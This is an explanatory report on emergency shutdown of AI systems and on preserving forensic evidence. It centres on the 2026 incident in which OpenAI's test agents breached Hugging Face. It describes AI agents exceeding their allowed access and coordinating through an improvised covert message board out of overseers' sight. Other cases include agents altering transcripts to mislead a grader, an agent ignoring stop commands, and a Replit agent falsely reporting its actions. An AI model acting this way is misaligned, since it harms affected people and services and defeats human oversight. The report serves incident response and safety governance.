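# Emergency shutdown of AI systems in research labs: who decides, and how the evidence is kept

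## What stopping an AI system involves and what records it can destroy

An emergency shutdown in an AI research lab is any act by which staff stop a model's activity because they believe it is causing harm or soon will. It can range from blocking the model's next answer to halting every copy in the company and permanently deleting the model. Staff usually have to decide quickly and with incomplete information, and their choice also affects how much anyone can later find out. Some of the most useful records of a system's behaviour exist only while the system is running, so shutting it down may stop the harm but also destroy the evidence needed to explain it.

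### A single run

Suppose a lab wants to know how well a new model repairs software. Researchers give the model a broken program and a command line, and leave it to work overnight. Labs call such a job a run, or a workload. The model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. During training the lab also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from particular moments, so what people call one model is often several slightly different ones.

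Inference is the computation by which a model's weights turn text into more text. On its own, a model doing inference can only write. Engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that connects it to tools. The program sends the model a task, and the model writes some reasoning and a command. The program then runs the command in a container, a closed-off part of a machine with its own files, and sends the result back to the model along with the earlier text. A run may repeat this loop thousands of times. The context window is the text the model has before it at any step. Its size is limited, so many agent programs replace the older part with a summary when it fills up, which engineers call compaction. The transcript is the stored record of the run, with the actions, the results and, where the lab keeps it, the written reasoning.

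Model inference and the agent's tools usually run on different machines, so a lab can stop the model from generating text while a command the agent started an hour earlier keeps running. Testing, unlike training, does not change the model's weights, so they hold no trace of what the agent did. All the information specific to the run is in the transcript, the machines' memory, files, and the logs of any services the agent accessed.

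### Degrees of stopping

A lab can stop a system in at least seven ways, and after each of them something may still be running.

| Stop | What ends | What may carry on | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny further model output | The agent's next step | Commands and scripts already under way | Little at first, though running code may overwrite files |
| Kill the process | That agent's loop | Programs it started elsewhere, scheduled tasks, other agents | The contents of memory, with any step not yet in the transcript |
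| Cut the network and revoke credentials | The agent's reach beyond its own machine | The agent itself, scripts on outside machines, accounts nobody has noticed | Little, unless the disconnection sets off a wipe |
| Take a shared service offline | Every job's use of that service | Agents with another route, copies of what they took from it | The service's memory and live connections, and its disks too if staff rebuild without copying |
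| Halt every run of the model | All training, testing and use of it | Overlooked checkpoints, models derived from it, scripts outside the lab | The memory of every run at once, unless staff take snapshots |
| Quarantine the weights (move them to restricted storage) | Ordinary use of the model | Copies nobody has found, processes that have already loaded the weights | Almost nothing |
| Delete the weights | Any use of the deleted copies | Copies nobody has found, everything the model left behind | All possibility of testing the model again |

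A shutdown method that disrupts the lab more does not necessarily destroy more evidence. Quarantine can halt a whole research programme but destroys almost nothing, while killing one process interrupts only one job but wipes its memory. Blocking output can leave the job's own code running, and a stop control may not work at all. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch did not work that September.

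OpenAI used most of these measures in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), staff found on 5 July that someone or something had gained administrator control of a shared store of software packages. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of containers that the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reimaged the machines they knew to be compromised, replacing the disks' contents with a clean copy. Reimaging removes an intruder's foothold, but it also destroys the evidence on the disk unless someone has copied the disk first.

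The same episode supports the table's third column. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported every run of the model family as shut down and had locked the weights away. They then found another checkpoint with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. Halting every run of a model requires a complete list of its copies. Other agents can also use material that earlier agents left behind, even after the earlier ones have stopped. On 19 July, agents powered by a different internal model found such material in a readable part of the package store and used it to regain administrator control.

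Some containment measures erase data. A table in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an open project of the standards body OASIS, lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as short-term measures for a model that keeps a memory between sessions. The table also calls for "forensic copies before containment", copies of the model's weights, and the preserved state of any vector database (a store of text that a model can search by meaning). Responders can follow all of this advice only if they make the copies before purging anything.

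### Evidence that disappears first

Volatile evidence is information that is lost when a process or machine is switched off. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an Internet Engineering Task Force best current practice, tells system administrators investigating break-ins to collect the shortest-lived data first. Its example order starts with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and the tables of running processes and network routes, then temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the physical layout of the network, and archival media. In this order, each item will probably still be there when the collector reaches it. A collector who starts with the disk may find that the memory has since been overwritten.

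Brezinski and Killalea write, "Don't shutdown until you've completed evidence collection." Shutting down may destroy much of the evidence, and an intruder may also have altered the shutdown routine to destroy the rest. Disconnecting the network is also risky, since an intruder can leave a "deadman switch", a program that wipes the evidence once it detects that it is offline. Brezinski and Killalea still advise the administrator to close off outside avenues for change before collecting anything, while keeping in mind what this may trigger.

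Several of their smaller rules carry over to AI labs. When examiners have to choose between collecting evidence and analyzing it, they collect first. They make an exact copy of the storage, then a copy of that copy, and work only on the second copy. They record every step with its time, and note how far each machine's clock has drifted, because otherwise nobody can put events from different machines in order. Procedures should run automatically where possible, for speed and accuracy, and automation is practically necessary with hundreds of agents on as many machines.

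The old rule does not account for an intruder that acts at machine speed while the collector works. Current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to that problem, although it is less specific about procedure. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the how-to detail of earlier editions because it changes too often for a fixed publication. It still treats incident data as evidence that must be preserved, even when nobody expects a prosecution, and says responders should protect the data's integrity and provenance, along with the record of their own actions.

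Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to balance quick recovery against the wish to watch the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. They describe diverting an attacker into a sealed environment to gather more evidence, but warn that the delay "can be dangerous" because the attacker could extend its access or reach other systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to administrator's access across several of its clusters in under 13 hours. Nelson and colleagues also suggest that organisations let their security software take some containment actions automatically, such as halting an infected container. An automatic halt is fast and works at any hour, but it discards the container's memory every time unless engineers have set it up to take a snapshot first, which is a copy of the running system's memory and disk.

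No comparable authority has written an order of collection for agents. The nearest thing is AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours after an agent has done harm. The website's maintainer signs only as ESI and describes a career in security operations and investigations. The playbook is a first version and, by its own account, has not yet been proven in a real incident. Its order starts with the live session, including the context window, followed by the process's memory and the agent's local files. Next come the model provider's logs (which may be kept for 30 days or less), the records of every service the agent used, whatever the agent published or sent, and the recollections of the people involved. Brezinski and Killalea provide enough support for the playbook's central claim, that stopping an agent destroys evidence, because a context window in memory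 is volatile in exactly their sense. The playbook's procedures deserve more caution because there is no standard for the forensic preservation of an agent's session at the point of failure, as the same maintainer notes in AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*.

Labs can prevent much of this loss before an incident begins. If the agent program writes each prompt, output and tool call to a separate machine as it happens, killing the process loses only the last few seconds of the record. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging all of these, along with times, model versions and an identifier that links entries from different systems to one session. It acknowledges that storage is limited and asks designers to decide what to keep as they build the system.

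### Killing an agent or freezing it

In one hypothetical case, a lab finds an agent reading data it should not access. The agent's transcript goes to a separate server only after each completed step, so the unfinished step is still in its machine's memory, along with the current context window and some passwords the agent has picked up. A shared server holds notes and a small program that other agents can read. A script that the agent planted is already running on a machine outside the lab and will keep running even if the lab stops the agent. OpenAI's agents left such a script on Hugging Face's servers.

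If the person on duty kills the process, the agent takes no further steps. The shared files survive, and so does the transcript up to the last completed step. The process's memory is lost, including the reasoning behind the step that raised the alarm. Any script the agent planted outside the process keeps running. If the agent planted it during the unfinished step, the script's address and the password that controls it may have existed only in the lost memory, in which case killing the process has made the script harder to find.

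Suspending the process takes no longer than killing it. The operating system stops giving it computing time but leaves its memory intact. Responders can then take a snapshot of the memory, check that it opens, and end the process. The snapshot preserves the unfinished step, the context window, and the passwords, which responders can use to identify the accounts to close. Taking the snapshot is slower, but the agent has already stopped acting. For one agent on a machine that the lab controls, suspending the process first greatly reduces the conflict between stopping the agent quickly and preserving evidence.

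Freezing has its own risks. Somebody can resume a frozen process by mistake. Freezing only the agent's main process leaves its helper programs running, so pausing the whole container or virtual machine is safer. The snapshot contains live passwords and perhaps working attack tools, so access to it must be as restricted as access to the weights. Snapshots of several hundred agents take up a lot of storage, and suspended jobs tie up expensive processors. The worst case is an agent that has taken over the machine beneath its container, as some of OpenAI's did. Brezinski and Killalea warn examiners not to trust the programs on a compromised system, which include the command that freezes a process. Responders then need to freeze the machine from a layer the agent has not reached, or cut the power and lose the contents of memory.

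Killing or freezing the agent leaves the files on the shared server and the script on the outside machine in place. Staff have to copy the files and block access to them, and ask the outside machine's owner to preserve it and stop the script. If the script monitors a regular signal from the agent, killing or freezing the agent may trigger it, because both stop the signal.

AI Investigations lists the options in an order that suits the example well: revoking the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, disconnecting the network, suspending the process, and killing it only if the harm continues. The responder takes the mildest measure that stops the harm. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI incidents similarly advises disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only, revoking its tokens, and preferring containment that staff can reverse. It also puts stopping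 ongoing harm first. If people are in physical danger, or if the milder measures have failed, killing the process is right even though evidence will be lost. Even then, someone should quickly photograph the screen and write down the time and who made the decision.

Telling an agent to stop cannot replace these measures, because the agent may keep running. In February 2026 an agent running on the software OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. It kept deleting despite repeated commands to stop, until the operator killed the process at the machine. AI Investigations reports that the usual explanation, context compaction, is the operator's own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it. Suspending the process would have preserved the context window as it stood at that moment, but not any text that compaction had already removed.

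Whether a stop can be reversed also affects who should be allowed to order it. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and the legal department is consulted. Some deliberation before a kill is understandable, because a mistaken one can destroy a long run and its records. A lab risks little by letting whoever is on duty order a freeze alone, since a mistaken freeze only delays the run until somebody lifts it.

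### Why a second run may not repeat the first

If a lab loses the memory of a run but still has the weights, running the model again may not reproduce what happened, because the model may answer the same prompt differently. Rerunning often works in ordinary software. Microsoft explains in its incident response guidance that responders used to trace a known path through the code, find the defect and prove the repair, because the same input produced the same fault.

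The main reason a run may not repeat is random sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. A small difference early in a run leads to a different command, a different result and a different context for everything after. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run contains 50 important decisions and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming out the same way again. The chance of repeating the whole sequence is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a per cent. Saving the settings and the starting point of the random draws helps, but large models run across many processors, and tiny rounding differences between runs can still change a draw. The Coalition for Secure AI concludes that labs must keep the raw outputs because they can't count on generating them again.

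An agent's surroundings also change, partly because of containment. After OpenAI's staff closed the routes its agents had used and removed the package store from the research environment, a new agent with identical weights would have found those routes closed and had no other agents to work with. The agents in July shared credentials, tools and findings on a message board they had improvised inside the store, and much of what each one did began with something another had posted. To reproduce a single agent's behaviour, investigators would need the board as it was when that agent acted.

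The exact checkpoint matters too. Some of the agents that set up a new board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when an earlier board and an unintended route to the internet were available. A checkpoint from before those weeks might well behave differently, even with the same name. Identifying the version is harder when a lab uses another company's model, because providers update models without notice. AI Investigations warns that within weeks nobody may be able to establish which version was running.

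Questioning the agent afterwards does not make up for missing records. In July 2025, an agent of the software company Replit deleted a live database and then falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. It had also fabricated records. AI Investigations treats an agent's account of itself as another output to explain, and advises responders to save the session before asking anything, because each question adds text to the context they are trying to preserve.

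Investigators can still estimate how often a behaviour occurs by running the system repeatedly in a sealed copy of the environment. If the behaviour appears in 3 runs out of 100, they know that the model is capable of it and roughly how often it occurs under those conditions, but not why it occurred during the incident. Seeing no occurrences is weaker evidence than it looks, because a behaviour with a true rate of 3 per cent will fail to appear in 100 independent runs about one time in twenty. A lab that ran ten thousand such jobs would then see it about 300 times. The lab can run more trials as its methods improve only if it has quarantined the weights instead of deleting them.

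## OpenAI's decisions from first warning to shutdown, May to July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI used the test to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the filters that keep its public models from hacking. The agents worked in containers with no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software from a shared package store, which could go online to fetch packages for them. The store was a JFrog product called Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use.

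In its technical report, OpenAI gives the times of the main events to the minute in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so readers can compare what staff knew with what the agents were doing. Staff had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but did not begin the lasting shutdown until 19 July.

### The sighting in late May

Agents started leaving notes for one another in the package store on 12 May, when one asked whether any other agent had a file it needed but could not reach. OpenAI had given them all the same login for the store, so they could do this without breaking in. On 26 May some agents, helped partly by the notes, got the store to fetch pages from the open internet. OpenAI reports that at about that time "an internal team" saw an agent using this message board and found instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.

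OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing else about this sighting. It has not named the team, given the exact day, or said whether the team told anyone, stopped any runs or preserved any records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a critical post in his AI newsletter, concludes that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's wording does not establish this. The team may have told somebody who did nothing, or may have thought the notes were odd but harmless.

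According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, soon after the sighting. The model had access to the package store and to the notes that earlier models had left there. The description fits the research model that later led the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that training had rewarded agents for collaborating through improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to turn to a message board during the July tests. If OpenAI had closed the board in late May, the new model would have trained without it, but it might still have picked up the habit, since OpenAI traces the habit partly to exercises in which it deliberately taught models to work together.

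### The advice of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about probing of the research network. Responders traced the probing to the ExploitGym evaluation. According to OpenAI, they linked it to agents that were using the store as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call response staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

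The run continued after the alert. OpenAI does not mention saving a copy of the message board that day, monitoring the agents more closely or searching the store for unfamiliar accounts. By 29 June the agents were running their own code on the store. They kept that control until late on 4 July, a week after the alert, when their traffic overloaded the store and the outage interrupted them.

An intrusion-detection tool had flagged what looked like an intruder, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. In ordinary security work, tracing an alarm to an authorised test usually closes the case, but AI agents can go beyond what a test allows. OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack the software in their tasks, but not to talk to each other or move through its network. It now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

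It is also unclear how much the responders understood at the time. OpenAI wrote its account in August, after weeks of investigation, and the phrase "improvised message board" may be a later description of something that was less clear to the responders in June. The staff's notes from 27 June would settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

### The server preserved on 5 July

While restoring the package store on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unknown repositories (sections of the store), changed settings and scripts that could run commands. They concluded that someone had taken administrator control and opened a security incident at 19:50. By 01:16 on 6 July, a rebuilt store was running, the old one was offline with its storage preserved, and the agents' credentials were revoked. Responders removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the route the agents had used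 to become administrators and reported the flaw to JFrog.

Willison says OpenAI deleted the messages, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, describes the clearing of the board as a side effect of the rebuild. Both accounts could be true even though the storage was preserved, if responders set the old disks aside and started the new store empty. Some record of the old store must have survived, because OpenAI can date its first post to 17:06 on 12 May.

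Responders handled the evidence well by the traditional standard, since they kept the storage before rebuilding. The store had held more than seven weeks of agents' notes. Anyone reading any notes that survived on the preserved disks could have seen that this was not an ordinary break-in. From 26 June, for instance, agents explained to each other on the board how to get requests out to the internet. But OpenAI does not mention anyone reading the notes before the tests resumed, and it has not disclosed when someone first did.

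OpenAI states that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet a team had seen an agent using the board in late May and, by OpenAI's account, responders had identified it on 27 June. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, at least two groups in the company knew about the board when the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not. Preserving the disks could not make up for this, because the leaders did not know there was anything on them to look for.

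The gap affected the repair. When an intruder has used a flaw in a server, a sensible response is to close the flaw, change the passwords and rebuild. Agents that pass discoveries to each other also raise the questions of whether they can still communicate through the rebuilt server and whether training is rewarding them for it. The responders closed the routes they knew about. They had no reason to ask whether an agent could post a message without the shared login, and three days later agents did so.

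### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It has not disclosed who approved this or what that person had to confirm first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store had failed on 6 July, which was some sign that the repair was working. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached a public website through it. By that afternoon a new message board was in use.

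No one saw this happen. OpenAI had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it admits in its blog post that they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, since OpenAI had tuned the monitors with hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident.

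Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI let its models go on training after the rebuild. The technical report lists the cyber evaluations as resuming on 7 July, which implies that they had been interrupted, but it does not mention a pause in training or establish that training continued. If it did continue, OpenAI's interruption in early July stopped the test in which staff had found the problem, but not the training that was helping to produce it.

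### The attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. Some were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they searched the internet for ways to pass. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed publicly, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by 16:07 they were running commands on one. In all, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry that OpenAI invited.

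OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack during these three days, so they made no decision to stop anything. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists among the main findings that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face's own defenders had ended the intrusion on their systems and that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the events when the two companies made contact.

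The attack also slowed because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, across two batches that had started at different times. METR could not find out why. A time limit or a technical fault would explain it, and either would have done more to limit the attack than anything OpenAI's staff did that week.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

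### From alert to full stop, 19 to 25 July

The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual use of the package store's credentials. The alert had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. Agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, and responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The shutdown widened over the next ten days.

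| Date | What OpenAI stopped or closed | What it kept or locked away |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | No mention of snapshots of the agents' memory |
| 20 July, first hours | Terminated six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts | A copy of the main message board, which METR dates to 20 July |
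| 20 July, whole day | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, initially cut all outbound network access from research containers, blocked the package store | Files from an outside storage account that agents had used |
| By 23 July | Reported all jobs using the research model's family as shut down | The weights, under restriction |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the research model, and for models derived from it | No further evidence mentioned |
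| 29 July | Shut down a checkpoint of the same family that staff had missed | No further evidence mentioned |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised it. At 15:59 they took over the machine running their container, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI does not explain the delay between the alert and the first stop. The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based, and responders still had to work out which of many jobs was responsible.

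According to OpenAI's timeline, someone deleted pods and storage volumes that the agents had created and carried out a cleanup at 17:11, before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI does not identify who did this. It may have been the agents, removing traces of their work while people were still investigating the alert, or responders, who would then have begun deleting things before they halted the agents. OpenAI also reimaged the compromised machines and started rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage, but does not report whether anyone first copied the disks to preserve evidence.

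Responders took more care with the outside storage account, where agents had been keeping files and stolen credentials. They preserved the files before removing them from public view, which is how OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it would have lost the evidence that prompted its call to Hugging Face and might have taken longer to discover its role. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

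OpenAI stopped the test first, then closed the agents' routes out, and then shut down the research model. This order made sense for limiting immediate harm, since the test was where staff could see the trouble. But it left other jobs able to use the model that had led the attack for up to three days after OpenAI connected that model to Hugging Face, though with much less network access. Staff reported every job as shut down on 23 July, but OpenAI still had training and inference to stop on 25 July and does not explain why. The derived models may account for some of this remaining work. The checkpoint found on 29 July suggests that someone may also have reported the shutdown as complete too early.

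### What a stop on 27 June would have changed

OpenAI has not put a figure on what it would have lost by stopping the evaluation on 27 June. The direct losses would have been unfinished test runs, the computing time to repeat them and some delay to the results. OpenAI had similar losses a week later, when the outage and the repair interrupted the same kind of work for about two days. Delay also has a safety drawback, because the company uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

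Whoever decides must weigh the cost of a pause against a loss that will probably not occur. Let C be the cost of a pause, L the loss if the warning turns out to be serious, p the chance that it is serious, and q the chance that a pause would then prevent the loss. Ignoring other benefits, pausing is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than C. If, to use invented numbers, the loss is 200 times the cost of a pause and a pause prevents half of such losses, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 1 per cent. On those assumptions, a lab should accept many pauses that turn out to be unnecessary.

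The events of early July help in estimating q, which is the hardest value to estimate. A stop on 27 June would very likely have prevented the outage. If responders had also searched the store, they could have found the two new administrator accounts within a day of their creation, before the agents were running their own code there. It is much less certain that a stop would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI did interrupt its cyber evaluations a week after 27 June, closed the known routes and restarted the evaluations. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again by a different route. An equally short stop in June, followed by the same repair, would probably have had the same result.

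Stopping the evaluation could have made a larger difference if nobody had been allowed to restart it until someone had explained how isolated agents were able to exchange messages. Finding the explanation would have meant reading the board, where agents were trading ways to reach the internet. The investigation might also have brought in the team that had seen the same thing in May. But by then the research model had already been training with access to the board for about two weeks, if it was the model that OpenAI started on 11 June. Stopping one evaluation would not have undone that training or ended it.

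Hindsight makes the alert look more distinctive than it may have seemed at the time. The on-call staff were working on a Saturday and did not know that the agents controlled the package store. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had heard about the internet access in May. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar alerts its staff had handled before. If there were hundreds, all harmless, the advice looks more reasonable. A fair judgment uses only what the responders had found by that day. According to OpenAI, they had found that agents meant to work alone were communicating and using a shared service to get further into the network. That already broke the conditions of the test and was enough to justify a pause while someone found out why.

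In its technical report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it writes that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The blog post is the stronger admission because it treats the lack of an earlier response as a fault. Neither document specifies which signals OpenAI means or singles out the advice of 27 June as a mistake.

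### Who had the power to stop

OpenAI's account does not identify anyone who held stop authority, the recognised power to stop a run without asking anyone else. In its account of 27 June, OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that someone else was to decide, but it does not name that person or role. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, which makes the decision theirs. If Axios is right, the on-call staff had the power to stop the run and chose not to. If they could only advise, either someone else accepted their advice or nobody made a decision and the run continued by default.

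OpenAI also does not state which role approved the restart on 7 July, who could have overruled it, or who ordered the halt to training on 25 July. It describes the July response as a company-wide effort whose teams reported regularly to executive leadership, which does not establish who could give an order. Its promised reforms include a clearer allocation of "decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their return, so it evidently found the existing allocation inadequate.

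Some of these omissions follow from the technical report's purpose. OpenAI limited it to technical lessons and said that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Mowshowitz complains that the report includes no reasoning from any OpenAI employee, and this is the most serious gap for anyone studying the decisions. The report describes what the agents did almost minute by minute, but it covers human choices in single sentences, usually without a name, a role or a reason. METR's inquiry did not fill the gap, because OpenAI's own investigation and response were outside its scope.

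*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. Its sources, employees who spoke anonymously, said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Brockman and Stuckey's role in security decisions does not establish that either could halt a research run, and the article does not connect either man with the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July.

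The article also describes pressure from executives to test quickly. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to run as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the company added no security measures. The reporters saw messages raising the employees' concerns, so the warning is better supported than the account of the reply. No one has shown that the people on call in June knew of this exchange. Still, if staff believed that executives wanted the tests done quickly, they would have had a reason to look for grounds to let the run continue.

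The records that could answer these questions may still exist, including the responders' notes from 27 June, any message the internal team sent in May and the approval for the restart. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident, and Axios reports that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

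## What investigators could reconstruct after the Hugging Face intrusion

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI held two large sets of records from the intrusion: the agents' transcripts and a copy of the message board where they had planned it. The company let three outside researchers read much of this material. The researchers worked out in detail what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and, to a fair extent, why, but they learned much less about the weeks before. Their brief excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and the question of how training had produced agents that behaved this way.

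### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

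OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, or how the company investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

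OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the researchers could study. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when the rebuild of the package store cleared the earlier board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July, but they had no data to check this against. The gap includes the alert of 27 June, so outsiders cannot tell what the on-call staff would have found if they had read the board that day.

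The copy of the later board held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were deliberate communication, which the researchers pieced together into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Their other main source was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

### Measuring what was missing

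A lab that selects records for an investigator can unintentionally leave out important ones. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

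For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the final set includes nearly all the agents that mattered and a little over 90 per cent of what they did on the board. Given the sample size, the usual statistical formula indicates that the true share could be between about 86 and 97 per cent.

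The extra transcripts added detail and also changed the findings. The researchers had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage in some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had handed out work to hundreds of others. They also discovered on that visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report written after the first visit would have left out both findings, and the researchers would have had no way of knowing it.

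Some of the remaining gaps came from how the test ran. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container, which returned the agent to an earlier state and removed the latest part of its transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent later found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stop early for unknown reasons. Agents also passed some files to each other through outside services.

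The transcripts also recorded only when each run began and ended, not when each action took place. OpenAI told the researchers that it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct these timestamps. The researchers estimated them instead, and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but less useful for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. In one case, METR could not tell whether three agents had made a discovery before the agent that spread it, or whether its estimates were wrong.

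The records also do not show why so many runs ended together at about 01:30 on 12 July, including the runs of all 11 agents that the researchers' software had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a time when they would all run out of budget, but it did not check the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. The software that schedules jobs on a computing cluster normally logs why each job ended, but the researchers worked mainly from the board and the transcripts.

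### Records the agents had altered

METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in small tests that were easy to recognise. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to mislead an automated grader that they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. METR found no plan to mislead human readers. It cannot rule out subtler alterations, because a successful one would be hard to detect and its search missed at least one case that the researchers knew about.

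OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if OpenAI's monitors read some other record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent erased what the system had already stored. OpenAI does not explain which is the case, and METR had no chance to ask because it did not see the report before publication.

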